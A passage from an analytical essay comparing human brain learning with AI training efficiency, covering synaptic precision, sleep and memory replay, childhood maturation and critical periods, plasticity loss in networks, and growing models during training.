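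But a brain may need less precision. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model's weights does more damage when the model has trained on more text per weight, perhaps because each weight then holds more information. A brain has very few experiences per synapse, so each synapse may store little information that imprecision could damage.

### What exact synapses would save

If a learner's weights store 4 to 5 bits, making them exact would save about 0.15 OOMs of operations. The 4-bit figure of 0.70 implies that a network with exact weights could do the same job with 30% fewer of them. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the 0.70 also includes the loss from rounding activities, and because Nvidia's larger model performed almost as well at 4 bits as at 8.

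The saving would be larger if cortical synapses store only one bit. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, 1-bit models did about as well as 3-bit models with a third as many weights. A 3-bit weight is worth between 0.43 and 1 exact weight, so an exact weight would replace roughly 3 to 7 one-bit weights, which would save 0.5 to 0.8 OOMs.

The saving from noiseless transmission is much less certain. If the brain needed ten noisy neurons to carry a signal that one reliable neuron could carry, removing the noise could save 1 OOM or more. But neurons already average out much of the noise across different inputs, and nobody knows how many of the brain's neurons exist only to repeat a signal. Davidson and Houlden do not mention noise in their estimate for physical constraints, and the evidence on stored precision gives little reason to raise that estimate.

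Exact weights would save almost no training examples. In the scaling laws, lower precision has the same effect as a smaller network, and by the Chinchilla rule the brain is already far too large for its data. With the constants DeepMind fitted to text, a network with 1e14 synapses and 1e9 data points would save well under 1% of its examples. Brains may not follow that formula, and removing useful noise could even increase the number of examples needed.

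A synapse that did not have to average over hundreds of spikes could reach a new strength in seconds instead of minutes. This would speed up learning only if the averaging is the bottleneck, and lasting memories take hours to form anyway.

Greater precision would use more energy. On one graphics processor, layers of the size used in a 7-billion-weight model ran 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. A developer who wants cheaper training therefore has good reason to reduce precision towards the brain's level.

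## Sleep

Lasting memories take hours to form, and part of that process happens during sleep. Sleep takes up a large share of a brain's time, while a machine can train continuously. The gain from training without sleep depends on what sleep does for learning.

### Time asleep by age

Adults need about 8 hours of sleep a day, and children need more. The table shows the US National Sleep Foundation's recommended ranges. Young children vary greatly in how long they actually sleep (Webb, Phillips and Roberts, 2024, *Mapping the physiological changes in sleep regulation across infancy and young childhood*).

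| Age | Recommended hours of sleep a day |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 14 to 17 |
| 4 to 11 months | 12 to 15 |
| 1 to 2 years | 11 to 14 |
| 3 to 5 years | 10 to 13 |
| 6 to 13 years | 9 to 11 |
| 14 to 17 years | 8 to 10 |
| 18 to 64 years | 7 to 9 |
| 65 years and over | 7 to 8 |

If sleep did nothing for learning, a person who slept a third of the time could learn just as much in two-thirds of the time by staying awake, a factor of 1.5, or 0.18 OOMs. Over the first thirty years of life, someone who slept the midpoint of the recommended range for each age would average about 9.5 hours a day, or 40% of the time, which raises the factor to 1.7, or 0.22 OOMs.

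The same upper limit applies to operations, because the usual estimate of 1e24 FLOP for lifetime learning counts every second of thirty years, including sleep. It doesn't apply to examples, because a sleeping person takes in almost nothing new.

Davidson and Houlden's low figure of 3 for relevant data assumes 8 hours of study a day, so it already includes the factor of 1.5 from sleep. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the 8 waking hours without study.

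### Replay in the hippocampus

In one account of how sleep helps learning, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, while the cortex learns slowly and keeps what it learns for longer. If the cortex made large changes after every event, it could overwrite older knowledge. But many events happen only once, so the cortex needs a way to learn from them gradually. In replay, the hippocampus repeats its activity from the event during sleep, which gives the cortex many chances to make small changes.

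Researchers can observe replay in rats. As a rat explores a maze, neurons in its hippocampus fire in an order that reflects its route. When the rat later sleeps or rests, the same neurons fire in the same order, or in reverse, during short bursts of activity called ripples. The review *Engram neurons* puts the speed of replay at about 20 times that of the original experience. At that speed, a brain could repeat an important event many times in one night, even though ripples are brief.

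Experiments suggest that replay helps form memories. The same review cites work in which longer ripples improved memory and disrupting replay prevented consolidation. In people, the strength and precision of replay predict how well they remember the next day, according to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*. *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* reports that strengthening the coordination between the hippocampus and the front of the cortex during sleep also improved people's memory.

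Replay may also help animals learn related material faster. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, rats that already knew six associations could learn new ones unusually quickly. Disrupting their ripples during sleep or rest after training on the new associations interfered with this fast learning, although the test used only four rats.

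Staying awake does not seem to fully substitute for sleep. In *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023) recorded from rats for about 12 hours after the rats had explored a new maze. Rats kept awake had at least as many ripples as sleeping rats, but they replayed the maze less.

### Weaker synapses after sleep

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, sleep researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, propose that sleep also reduces the overall strength of synapses. According to their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, this offsets the effect of learning during the day, which mainly strengthens synapses.

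If synapses did not weaken during sleep, they would take up more and more space and energy. Neurons would also respond to too many different inputs, which would make it harder to learn anything new. During sleep, the brain spontaneously activates old and new memories. Synapses that are strongly and consistently active keep their strength, and the others weaken. Tononi and Cirelli argue that this has to happen while the brain is cut off from its surroundings, because otherwise whatever the animal was seeing or hearing would determine which memories became active.

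Strong synapses are larger than weak ones, so the hypothesis predicts that synapses shrink during sleep. De Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* by using electron microscopes to compare three groups of four mice. One group had slept for most of the previous seven hours. The researchers had kept the second group awake during the same hours by giving the mice new objects to explore. The third group had been naturally awake at night, when mice are usually active. The team measured 6,920 synapses in areas of the cortex that handle touch and movement, and the people who traced them did not know which group each sample came from.

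The contact area between the two sides of a synapse was about 18% smaller after sleep than after either kind of wakefulness. The two awake groups did not differ, so neither the time of day nor the stress of staying awake explains the result. Small and medium-sized synapses shrank in proportion to their size. The largest 20% did not measurably change, which might help protect established memories.

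An 18% reduction after sleep means synapses were about 22% larger after wakefulness. If they grew that much every day and never shrank, they would be about seven times as large after ten days. Something must therefore reverse the growth, although this does not prove that only sleep can. The study compared different mice, so it could not follow individual synapses, and it did not test the animals' memory.

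Later results are less consistent. In *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* (2020), Cirelli and Tononi report differences between the cortex and the hippocampus. *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density* found that after sleep, mice had fewer spines, the tiny bulbs that receive signals, whereas de Vivo and colleagues had found no change in the density of synapses. It also found more of a protein on the sending side's packets of neurotransmitter. The two sides of a synapse may therefore change in opposite directions, so its size on the receiving side may not show its overall strength.

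Replay and synaptic homeostasis are compatible. The brain could repeat important experiences during sleep while weakening synapses that do not contribute to them.

### How much sleep helps people remember

*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments in which people missed at least one full night of sleep. Missing sleep after learning reduced memory by 0.28 standard deviations, and missing it before learning reduced memory by 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who slept remembered more than about 61% of those who stayed awake after learning, and more than about 73% of those who stayed awake before it.

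The larger effect fits the idea that sleep restores the brain's ability to learn, but tired people also pay less attention. Fatigue may have affected the smaller figure too, because missing sleep after learning had a stronger effect when people took the test before catching up on sleep. Alternatively, the brains of those who had caught up may have consolidated the memories a night late. Newbury and colleagues also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and most of the experiments were too small to detect the effects reliably, so the true effects may be smaller.

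Sleep might help memory simply by keeping new information away. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for meaningless syllables. *Memory for Semantically Related and Unrelated Declarative Information* reports that he forgot only 2.1% over 15 hours mostly spent asleep, but three times as much over the next 24. He didn't believe sleep could explain this. Forty years later, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach confirmed that people remember more after sleep. They concluded that forgetting happens when new experiences interfere with old memories, and that sleep merely delays this.

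If sleep actively strengthens memories, they should resist interference better afterwards. A small but influential 2006 study found this when people learned overlapping material after a night's sleep or a day awake. Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, repeated the procedure but could not reproduce the result. Abel, Nickl and colleagues (2023), in *The role of sleep for memory consolidation*, describe the evidence since 2006 as mixed. It is also unclear whether sleep favours useful memories. Two experiments in *Future-relevant memories are not selectively strengthened during sleep* found that people remembered more after sleep, but expecting a test did not change the benefit.

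People may not have to be asleep to consolidate memories. *Resting States and Memory Consolidation* (Humiston, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) combined ten studies and found that quiet rest with closed eyes improved verbal memory by 0.38 standard deviations, but its own new experiment found no significant benefit. *Effects of wakeful rest on memory consolidation* (2025) estimates that people spend about half of their waking hours in some offline state. If waking rest is enough for some consolidation, the brain needs a break from new input more than it needs to be unconscious.

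Stronger evidence that sleep matters comes from young animals. Covering one of a kitten's eyes makes its visual cortex respond more strongly to the other eye. *Roles for Sleep in Neural and Behavioral Plasticity* describes experiments in which sleep enhanced this change, and depriving kittens of non-rapid eye movement (non-REM) sleep prevented the enhancement.

These results don't show how many extra lessons would make up for a lost night of sleep, so they can't establish how much sleep improves learning efficiency.

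### Mitochondria and the need for sleep

Some of the need for sleep may have little to do with memory. *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep* (Sarnataro, Velasco et al., 2025) compared gene activity in rested and sleep-deprived fruit flies. In the neurons that make flies sleep, the genes that became more active after sleep loss almost all help produce ATP in mitochondria. The mitochondria in these neurons had also broken into smaller pieces, and they recovered after the flies slept.

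Mitochondria make ATP by passing electrons along a chain of proteins. *A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure* explains how this could make a fly sleepy. After sleep loss, the supply of electrons exceeds what the fly's sleep-control neurons need to make ATP. Some electrons escape and react with oxygen, and the products damage fats in the cell's membranes. The neurons detect the damaged fats and trigger sleep. When Sarnataro and colleagues gave the excess electrons another way out of the chain, sleep loss had less effect on the mitochondria.

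These experiments concern what makes a fly sleepy, which may differ from what its brain does during sleep. If animals must sleep anyway to maintain their cells, consolidation could have evolved to use the same hours with little added disadvantage. Sleep length would then be a poor guide to how much time consolidation needs. Computer chips have no mitochondria, so machines do not have this part of the need for sleep.

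### Replay in artificial networks

AI developers have used replay for decades, mostly in reinforcement learning. In experience replay, a system stores what happened after each of its actions and trains on the stored examples repeatedly, mixed with new ones. This helps it learn more from each example and avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that performing at least ten times as many updates per example as usual can greatly reduce the number of examples a system needs. The extra updates require more computation.

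Language models also benefit from replay when they learn new material in stages. *SuRe* (2025) tested different amounts of replay, giving priority to examples the model had predicted poorly. With the best method, accuracy was 76.1% when the model replayed one old example for every two new ones, and 69.4% when it replayed one for every sixteen. The higher rate adds 50% to the number of training examples, and the lower rate adds about 6%. Replay can also be a better use of computation than a larger network. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 560 million weights and replay performed about as well as one with a billion weights and no replay.

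A network can replay old skills without keeping old examples. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) describes methods that generate imitations of earlier examples, which prevented forgetting on simple problems. *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks* (Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that received only noise during replay, rather than imitations.

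In one experiment, a network learned to recognise images a few categories at a time, with a sleep-like phase after each group. During this phase, input pixels switched on at random, more often if they had been brighter on average in earlier images. A local learning rule strengthened a connection when the receiving neuron fired after the sending one, and weakened it when only the receiving neuron fired. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the sleep-like phase raised accuracy across all ten categories from 19% to 45%, compared with 72% when the same network trained on every category at once. The random input contained no specific images, so much of the forgotten knowledge must still have been in the weights.

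The sleep-like phase took about as much computation as learning another group of categories, so it roughly doubled the total. With 0.75% of the old images available for ordinary replay, adding the sleep-like phase raised accuracy from 39% to 58%. A method that restricts how weights can change during ordinary training also protects old skills, without an offline phase. It reached 77% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 48% for the sleep-like phase, but did worse on CIFAR-10.

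### Offline computation for language models

Recent research uses the word "sleep" for several different things. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin, Snell and colleagues had language models study a document or problem and write down useful conclusions before anyone asked a question about it. The models then needed about a fifth as many tokens to answer equally well. When ten questions shared the same material, weighted token use per question fell by a factor of 2.5 on average. The weighting counts each token written while a user waits as ten tokens written offline, so the result does not show that the total number of operations fell. The models' weights stayed the same, so this is closer to preparing notes for an exam than to forming a memory. *Cartridges* (2025) uses offline training to create a compact memory of a collection of texts, so that answering later questions about them takes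 fewer computing resources.

Other methods do change what a model remembers. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) studied models that can keep only a limited amount of text available at once. Before deleting the text, a model goes over it several times and stores what it needs in temporary weights. During training, the model learns how to update these weights. This method helped most with questions that required several steps of reasoning about the deleted text.

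Six months later, *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Transformers that keep all the text. After every 256 tokens, the model rereads the latest passage and improves its stored representation of it. In tests on unfamiliar computer code, this let a model with 1.2 billion weights predict equally well from less than half as much preceding code.

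*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) describes a system that more closely resembles a full night's sleep. The system first moves knowledge from rapidly changing parts of the network to newly activated weights in more stable parts. In a "dreaming" stage, it then writes its own practice material and learns to write the kind that improves its performance. When models were tested on questions about a passage they had studied but could no longer see, dreaming accounted for most of the gain, as accuracy fell from 48.9% to 35.7% without it. An earlier method that also trains on self-written material reached 46.7%, so the new system's advantage was small.

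| Method | Extra computation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-driven replay, Tadros and colleagues | About as much as learning each new group | Accuracy on old and new categories rises from 19% to 45% |
| Four passes before deleting text, Lee and colleagues, May 2026 | Roughly 4 times the training computation | Accuracy on six-step arithmetic problems rises from 42% to 62% |
| Two passes over each passage, Lee and colleagues, November 2026 | About twice the training computation | 2.1 times less context needed |
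| Four passes over each passage, Lee and colleagues, November 2026 | About 4 times the training computation | 2.4 times less context needed |
| Consolidation and dreaming, Behrouz and colleagues | Writing and training on practice texts, five per passage in the 200-passage test | Accuracy on studied facts rises from 33% to 49% |

In the November results, going from two passes to four doubles the training computation but reduces the context needed by only another 12%. The comparison used the same amount of training text for every model. A developer might have gained as much by spending the extra computation on a larger model, although that model would also need more computation to run.

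### Consolidating without stopping

While an animal sleeps, its brain consolidates memories, but the animal cannot act. AI developers can avoid this interruption by training one copy of a model while other copies keep working, then replacing them with the improved version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which a separate background process reorganises an agent's stored memories. Developers can review the changes before the agent uses them.

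Consolidation still takes computation. An adult sleeps about one hour for every two hours awake, so if the brain computes at the same rate asleep and awake, sleep adds 50% to its waking computation. In AI training, replaying one old example for every two new ones also adds 50%, and the methods in the table with a figure for training computation add at least 100%. These systems are so different from brains that the comparison is only suggestive, but it doesn't indicate that the brain uses an unusually large share of its computation for consolidation.

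Language models need less consolidation during their initial training because developers collect the text in advance and shuffle it, which mixes subjects together from the start. A person cannot shuffle experience this way, and neither can an AI system that has to keep learning from events as they happen. Such a system may need replay or some other way to protect what it learned earlier.

### What removing sleep would save

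Removing sleep would save at most 0.18 OOMs of operations, or 0.22 if people slept the recommended hours from birth to age thirty. This limit is firm because it follows from the share of time people spend asleep. The real saving is probably smaller. If half of the brain's computation during sleep helped it learn, and a machine had to do the same work, the saving would fall to a factor of 1.2, or 0.08 OOMs.

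Going without sleep would not save any training examples. A learner that stopped consolidating memories might need more examples, since replay lets it learn more from each one. In machines, adding a sleep-like process reduced the context needed by 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude, but only in fairly small models and with 2 to 4 times the training computation.

A machine that consolidates on separate hardware while it continues to learn could cut elapsed time by the full factor of 1.5. It would save at most a third of the energy, and probably less, because the brain uses less energy in deep sleep than when awake and the machine would still need energy for consolidation.

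## Childhood, brain maturation and critical periods

The human brain takes more than twenty years to finish developing, while most artificial networks have all their weights from the first step of training. Some of a person's thirty years of lifetime learning may therefore be spent waiting for tissue to mature, which a machine could skip. Children spend the rest of childhood learning, which a machine also has to do in some form. An unfinished brain might even learn some things better than a mature one.

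### The maturation schedule

Most of a person's neurons exist at birth, and afterwards it is mainly their connections that change. Young children's neurons form far more synapses than the adult brain keeps. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* reports that synapse density peaks at 2 to 3 years of age and that the brain reaches its adult size at around six. In 1979, the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher found about 50% more synapses per unit of volume in the frontal cortex at ages one to two than in adults.

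The brain then prunes the surplus connections, mainly those that get little use. Pruning peaks in late childhood and adolescence. Overproduction followed by pruning lets experience select connections that the genome is too small to specify individually.

Axons also gain myelin gradually, fastest in the first ten years and then more slowly into adulthood. The visual cortex reaches its peak number of synapses within about a year of birth, while the frontal regions, which support planning and self-control, keep pruning synapses through adolescence and are among the last to finish adding myelin.

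### The energy use of a child's brain

Extra synapses use extra energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) combines brain scans from birth to adulthood to estimate the brain's glucose uptake, and compares this with the whole body's energy needs.

| Brain's share of the body's energy | Males at birth | Females at birth | Males at childhood peak | Females at childhood peak |
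|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used at rest | 52.5% | 59.8% | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Total daily energy needs | 35.4% | 38.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |

The brain's demand for energy peaks at about age four or five. Children gain weight most slowly at that age, and as the demand falls afterwards, their growth speeds up in proportion until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that the human body grows slowly in childhood because the brain uses so much energy. In Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*, an article from Harvard University, Kuzawa attributes the peak to surplus synapses, since the brain has almost stopped growing by then.

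The evidence for this trade-off is suggestive, but two curves that mirror each other across age groups do not prove that one causes the other. The glucose estimates came from 36 people and the brain volumes from 402, according to the news agency Kazinform.

A five-year-old's body uses roughly 44 watts at rest. If the brain takes two-thirds of that, it uses about 29 watts, compared with 20 for an adult brain. The true figure may be lower. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that the brain uses glucose at twice the adult rate from about age four to nine, but that at age six it uses only 25% more oxygen than an adult brain. Glucose yields little ATP unless the cell burns it with oxygen. Even ten years at 30 watts would add only a sixth to the energy a brain uses in thirty years.

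Kuzawa and colleagues suggest that childhood is long partly because food was scarce. That limit would not apply to a machine that runs on mains electricity and has no body to grow. But they also describe childhood as a time of intense learning, so their account does not show that much of the time is wasted.

### How critical periods open and close

A critical period is a stage of development in which experience shapes a brain function more strongly than it can later. The best-known example is the shift in a kitten's visual cortex toward responding to the open eye when the other is covered, which hardly happens in an adult cat. Children with an untreated cataract or squint can develop amblyopia, a weakness of vision in one eye that remains even after surgeons correct the original defect.

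In the visual cortex, the critical period starts when certain inhibitory neurons mature. These neurons release GABA, a chemical that makes other neurons less likely to fire. Mice that produce too little GABA do not enter the critical period at the usual age, but Takao Hensch and colleagues found that diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect, could start it in these mice at any age.

The brain later adds molecular brakes that hold its connections in place. One is the perineuronal net, a mesh of sugars and proteins that forms around the same inhibitory neurons. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected the visual cortex of adult rats with an enzyme that breaks down these nets. Covering one eye then shifted the cortex's responses towards the other eye, as it normally does only in young rats. Another brake is Lynx1, a protein that weakens the response to a chemical involved in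 attention. In 2010 Hirofumi Morishita and colleagues showed that mice without Lynx1 keep their visual plasticity as adults and can recover from amblyopia.

There is a hint that drugs could partly reopen critical periods in people. In a 2013 trial, Judit Gervain and colleagues gave 24 men valproate, an epilepsy drug that reopens a visual critical period in mice. The men were slightly better at naming musical notes by ear on valproate than on a placebo. People normally learn to do this only through training in early childhood. The trial was too small to show much about learning in general.

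Removing a brake also has a disadvantage. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and colleagues broke down the nets in adult mice's amygdala, a region involved in fear. Fear memories formed afterwards were easy to erase, as they are in very young mice. The Algernon argument applies well here, because losing a single gene is enough to keep the visual cortex plastic. The brake's most likely benefit is protecting what the brain has already learned.

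### Grammar after the age of 17

Evidence from kittens and musical notes has little bearing on the skills that matter to forecasters. Language is a closer test, because it is complex and people start learning second languages at every age.

Earlier studies mostly compared how well people eventually spoke a language with the age at which they began learning it. This comparison does not show when the ability to learn declines. Suppose mastering a language takes ten years and the ability to learn one disappears at 15. Anyone who starts after age 5 will then fall short, even though a six-year-old learns just as well as a four-year-old.

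Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, separated the two using data from 669,498 people aged 7 to 89 who took an online grammar quiz that spread on social media. Their model estimated learning ability from each person's current age, age at first exposure and years of experience. Ability stayed level until age 17.4 and then declined, with the rate of learning falling by about half. According to Science News Explores' *Your window to learn new languages may still be open*, people who began after the age of 10 to 12 never became as proficient as those who started earlier, apparently because they had too few years left before the decline. Scores still rose slightly until about age 30.

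Critics objected that the model itself favoured a sudden drop. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, therefore added new participants, weighted the questions by difficulty and fitted a more flexible curve that could also describe a gradual decline. Their four estimates of the age at which the drop begins ranged from 17.9 to 18.3 years.

van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, fitted separate curves to different kinds of learner in the original data. A continuous curve worked better for people who spoke only English, for bilinguals and for those who moved to an English-speaking country early. Only later immigrants and people who learned English abroad showed a break, at 19.0 and 18.6 years. Van der Slik and colleagues attribute it to schooling, since many people stop having lessons at about that age. In an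 earlier reanalysis of two smaller data sets, Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, had found no consistent critical period at all.

The cut-off at age 17.4 therefore looks much too precise, and Chen and Hartshorne's flexible curve does not resolve the objection about schooling. A biological decline in grammar learning remains possible, but its size is uncertain. Adults learn a new language faster than children in the first few months, probably because they already know another language and can study deliberately.

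### Is immaturity a handicap or a help?

Elissa Newport proposed the "less is more" hypothesis in 1990, arguing that children learn languages well because they can take in so little at once. As *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) summarises the reasoning, limited attention and memory force infants to notice local patterns, such as where one word ends and the next begins, and they build on these patterns as their capacity grows.

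A small memory might help by reducing the number of pairings between form and meaning that a learner has to sort out. Suppose a word has three parts and its meaning has three components. A learner who considers every combination of parts and every combination of components has 7 × 7 = 49 pairings to sort out, while one who can hold only one part and one component at a time has 3 × 3 = 9.

In 1993 Jeffrey Elman tested the idea with a small network that predicted the next word in artificial sentences. Some sentences had a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "the boys who chase the dog run". The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences, and also when he used the full range but erased the network's memory every few words at first, then gradually less often.

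Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not confirm this in 1999. They trained similar networks, which learned at least as well when they saw complex sentences from the start. The advantage of starting with complex sentences grew when the sentences were more like real language, with meanings that restricted which words went together. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed because its initial weights were extremely small, which made learning very slow. A network that starts with simple sentences may also come to rely on short patterns that it later has to unlearn.

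Work on Transformers has revived the idea. In 2025 Masato Mita and colleagues reported that a small model learned grammar better when its memory for earlier words lengthened during training, although *Beyond Static and Linear* points out that they tested only one model configuration. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) also found that models learned language better when their memory of earlier words faded. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) describes several other attempts to use limited memory in models that learn from about as many words as a child hears.

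Developers of large models often start with shorter passages too, but they do so to save computation, since comparing every token with every earlier one takes many more operations in a long passage. DeepSeek-V3 did most of its training on passages of about 4,000 tokens and moved to much longer ones at the end. This order saves computation whether or not it improves what the model learns.

Rhodri Cusack, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Christine Charvet propose in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024) that infants spend their early months learning a general model of the world from what they see and hear, which could be another reason these months are valuable. Language models learn in a similar order, with broad training on unlabelled text before training for particular tasks. Cusack and his colleagues also argue that human brains are not especially immature at birth compared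 with those of other species at equivalent stages of brain development, and that many of their systems already work. They dispute the common explanation that human babies are so helpless because they have to be born before their heads grow too large for the birth canal, while their brains are still immature.

This would explain why babies learn so much before they can do anything useful with it. The argument rests on a comparison, though, and nobody has measured how much longer later learning would take without those months. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that each new stretch of experience teaches children more words than the last. That fits the idea that early learning makes later learning easier, but a maturing brain could produce the same pattern.

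The evidence that a small memory helps is weak and depends on the details of the network. The case for early general learning is stronger, but it supports counting infancy as training rather than as a delay.

### Critical periods in artificial networks

Artificial networks have no perineuronal nets or Lynx1, so they can show whether critical periods need molecular brakes. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract by first training a network on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures. They then trained it on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs (passes through the data), as much normal training as an unimpaired network received.

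If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or no harm when it began later in training. The curves resemble those from kittens that lost the use of one eye at different ages.

The kind of deficit also mattered. Turning the pictures upside down caused no lasting harm, much as adults can adapt to glasses that invert their view. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them, perhaps because the network learned from blurred pictures that fine detail does not exist. Similarly, keeping young animals in the dark does less harm than letting them see badly, and it prolongs their critical period.

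Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights. This dependence rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy kept improving slightly. They compared the pattern to the growth and pruning of synapses in monkeys, and suggested that the physical loss of connections may be a result of learning rather than the cause of lost plasticity. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found similar critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. In these networks, the periods depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

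Language models behave differently from people. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of model, with 125 to 137 million weights, on English and either German or Finnish. Some models trained on both languages from the start, and others started English only after finishing the first language. The late starters learned English at least as well as the models trained on both throughout. This was still broadly true when they spent 48 epochs on the first language instead of 6.

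The models that started English late also lost most of their first language, whereas adults who emigrate usually keep theirs. Constantinescu and colleagues then added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the first language. With the penalty, the models kept more of that language but learned English much worse, reproducing both the retention and the poorer learning seen in people. So plasticity does not have to fall as a by-product of successful learning, but this is only weak evidence that biology causes the fall in people.

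The results for images and for language are compatible. Blur removed information that the early layers needed, and the network organised itself without it. A first language provides most of what a model needs for a second, so switching languages is more like turning the images upside down than blurring them. Constantinescu and colleagues found that training on Java, a programming language, prepared a model for English grammar better than most human languages did. For a machine, a critical period is mainly a reason not to begin training with poor data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to detect when the critical period occurs, so that developers can limit compute-intensive training techniques to the epochs where they help.

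### Loss of plasticity

Machines can also become worse at learning when they train for a very long time. This differs from forgetting, because a network may keep its old skills and still struggle to learn new ones.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of tasks, each to tell two categories of ImageNet photographs apart. On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. Many of their units had almost stopped responding, and their weights had grown large. Some popular techniques, including dropout, made the problem worse.

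Dohare and colleagues largely solved the loss of plasticity in artificial neural networks by continually resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values, which kept the networks learning well throughout the tests. Penalising large weights also helped. A developer can therefore restore a network's plasticity with a few lines of code, while researchers have to alter an animal's genes or inject an enzyme to restore its plasticity.

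In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 to 314 million weights. The models cycled through eight languages, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, training on the other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, though the effect was small. The slowdown also appeared in three models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

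Larger models held out longer. If *P* is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, the decline began after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. For a model with a billion weights the fitted formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights about 9 trillion. This roughly agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which models with a billion weights became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens.

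These amounts are 1,300 to 1,800 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. A developer who follows that rule would finish training long before plasticity declined, but many train small models for much longer because small models are cheap to run. Brains are at the opposite extreme, since they seem to have far more synapses than data points. If anything like the formula applied to brains, too much learning could not explain why adults are less plastic than children, and active braking of plasticity would be the more likely explanation.

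### Growing a model during training

A developer can also imitate childhood by starting with a small network and enlarging it during training. The small network has fewer weights, so early training takes fewer operations per token. If a network has half its layers for the first half of its training and all of them for the second, it needs 25% fewer operations for the same number of examples. The method saves computation only if the enlarged network ends up performing as well as one that was full-sized throughout.

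*Growing Transformers* (2025) traces the approach to Net2Net, a 2016 method for building a larger network that initially gives the same answers as a smaller one. Most later methods for Transformers copy trained layers and let the copies change separately. *Growing to See* (2026) does this for models that process images. In 2024, Wenyu Du and colleagues stacked copies of a small language model to make one with 7 billion weights. It took 194 billion tokens to match a model trained from scratch on 300 billion, about a third fewer.

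InfiX AI's *InfiX-V1* (2026) compared training mixture-of-experts models at full depth with starting from fewer layers and adding more during training, across many model sizes. Models deepened once reached the same prediction accuracy with about 20% less computation, including the computation used before the layers were added. In a model with 16 billion weights, adding layers raised the average score on 11 tests by 4.8 points at equal computation, while adding experts and using more of them for each token raised it by only 0.7.

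InfiX AI then enlarged a model in four steps during training, to 209 billion weights. It reports about 8 times as much "intelligence per compute" as the next best model, by a measure it defined itself. Enlarging the model during training probably accounts for less than half of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Even if each step saved 20% of the compute and the savings multiplied, the total gain would be a factor of 2.4. The rest would have to come from other differences, such as the choice of training data.

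Growing a network during training may help more in larger runs. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) started with zero or one layer between input and output, added layers during training, and found that the advantage over training a full-sized network from the start increased with the amount of computation.

InfiX AI compares its method to a child growing into a researcher, but a child's brain does not save operations by starting small. It has nearly as many neurons as an adult's brain and more synapses. The extra synapses may mean that a young brain performs more operations per second than an adult one. If it performed twice as many for the first ten years, the lifetime total would be a third higher, which is negligible next to the uncertainty in the 1e24 FLOP estimate.

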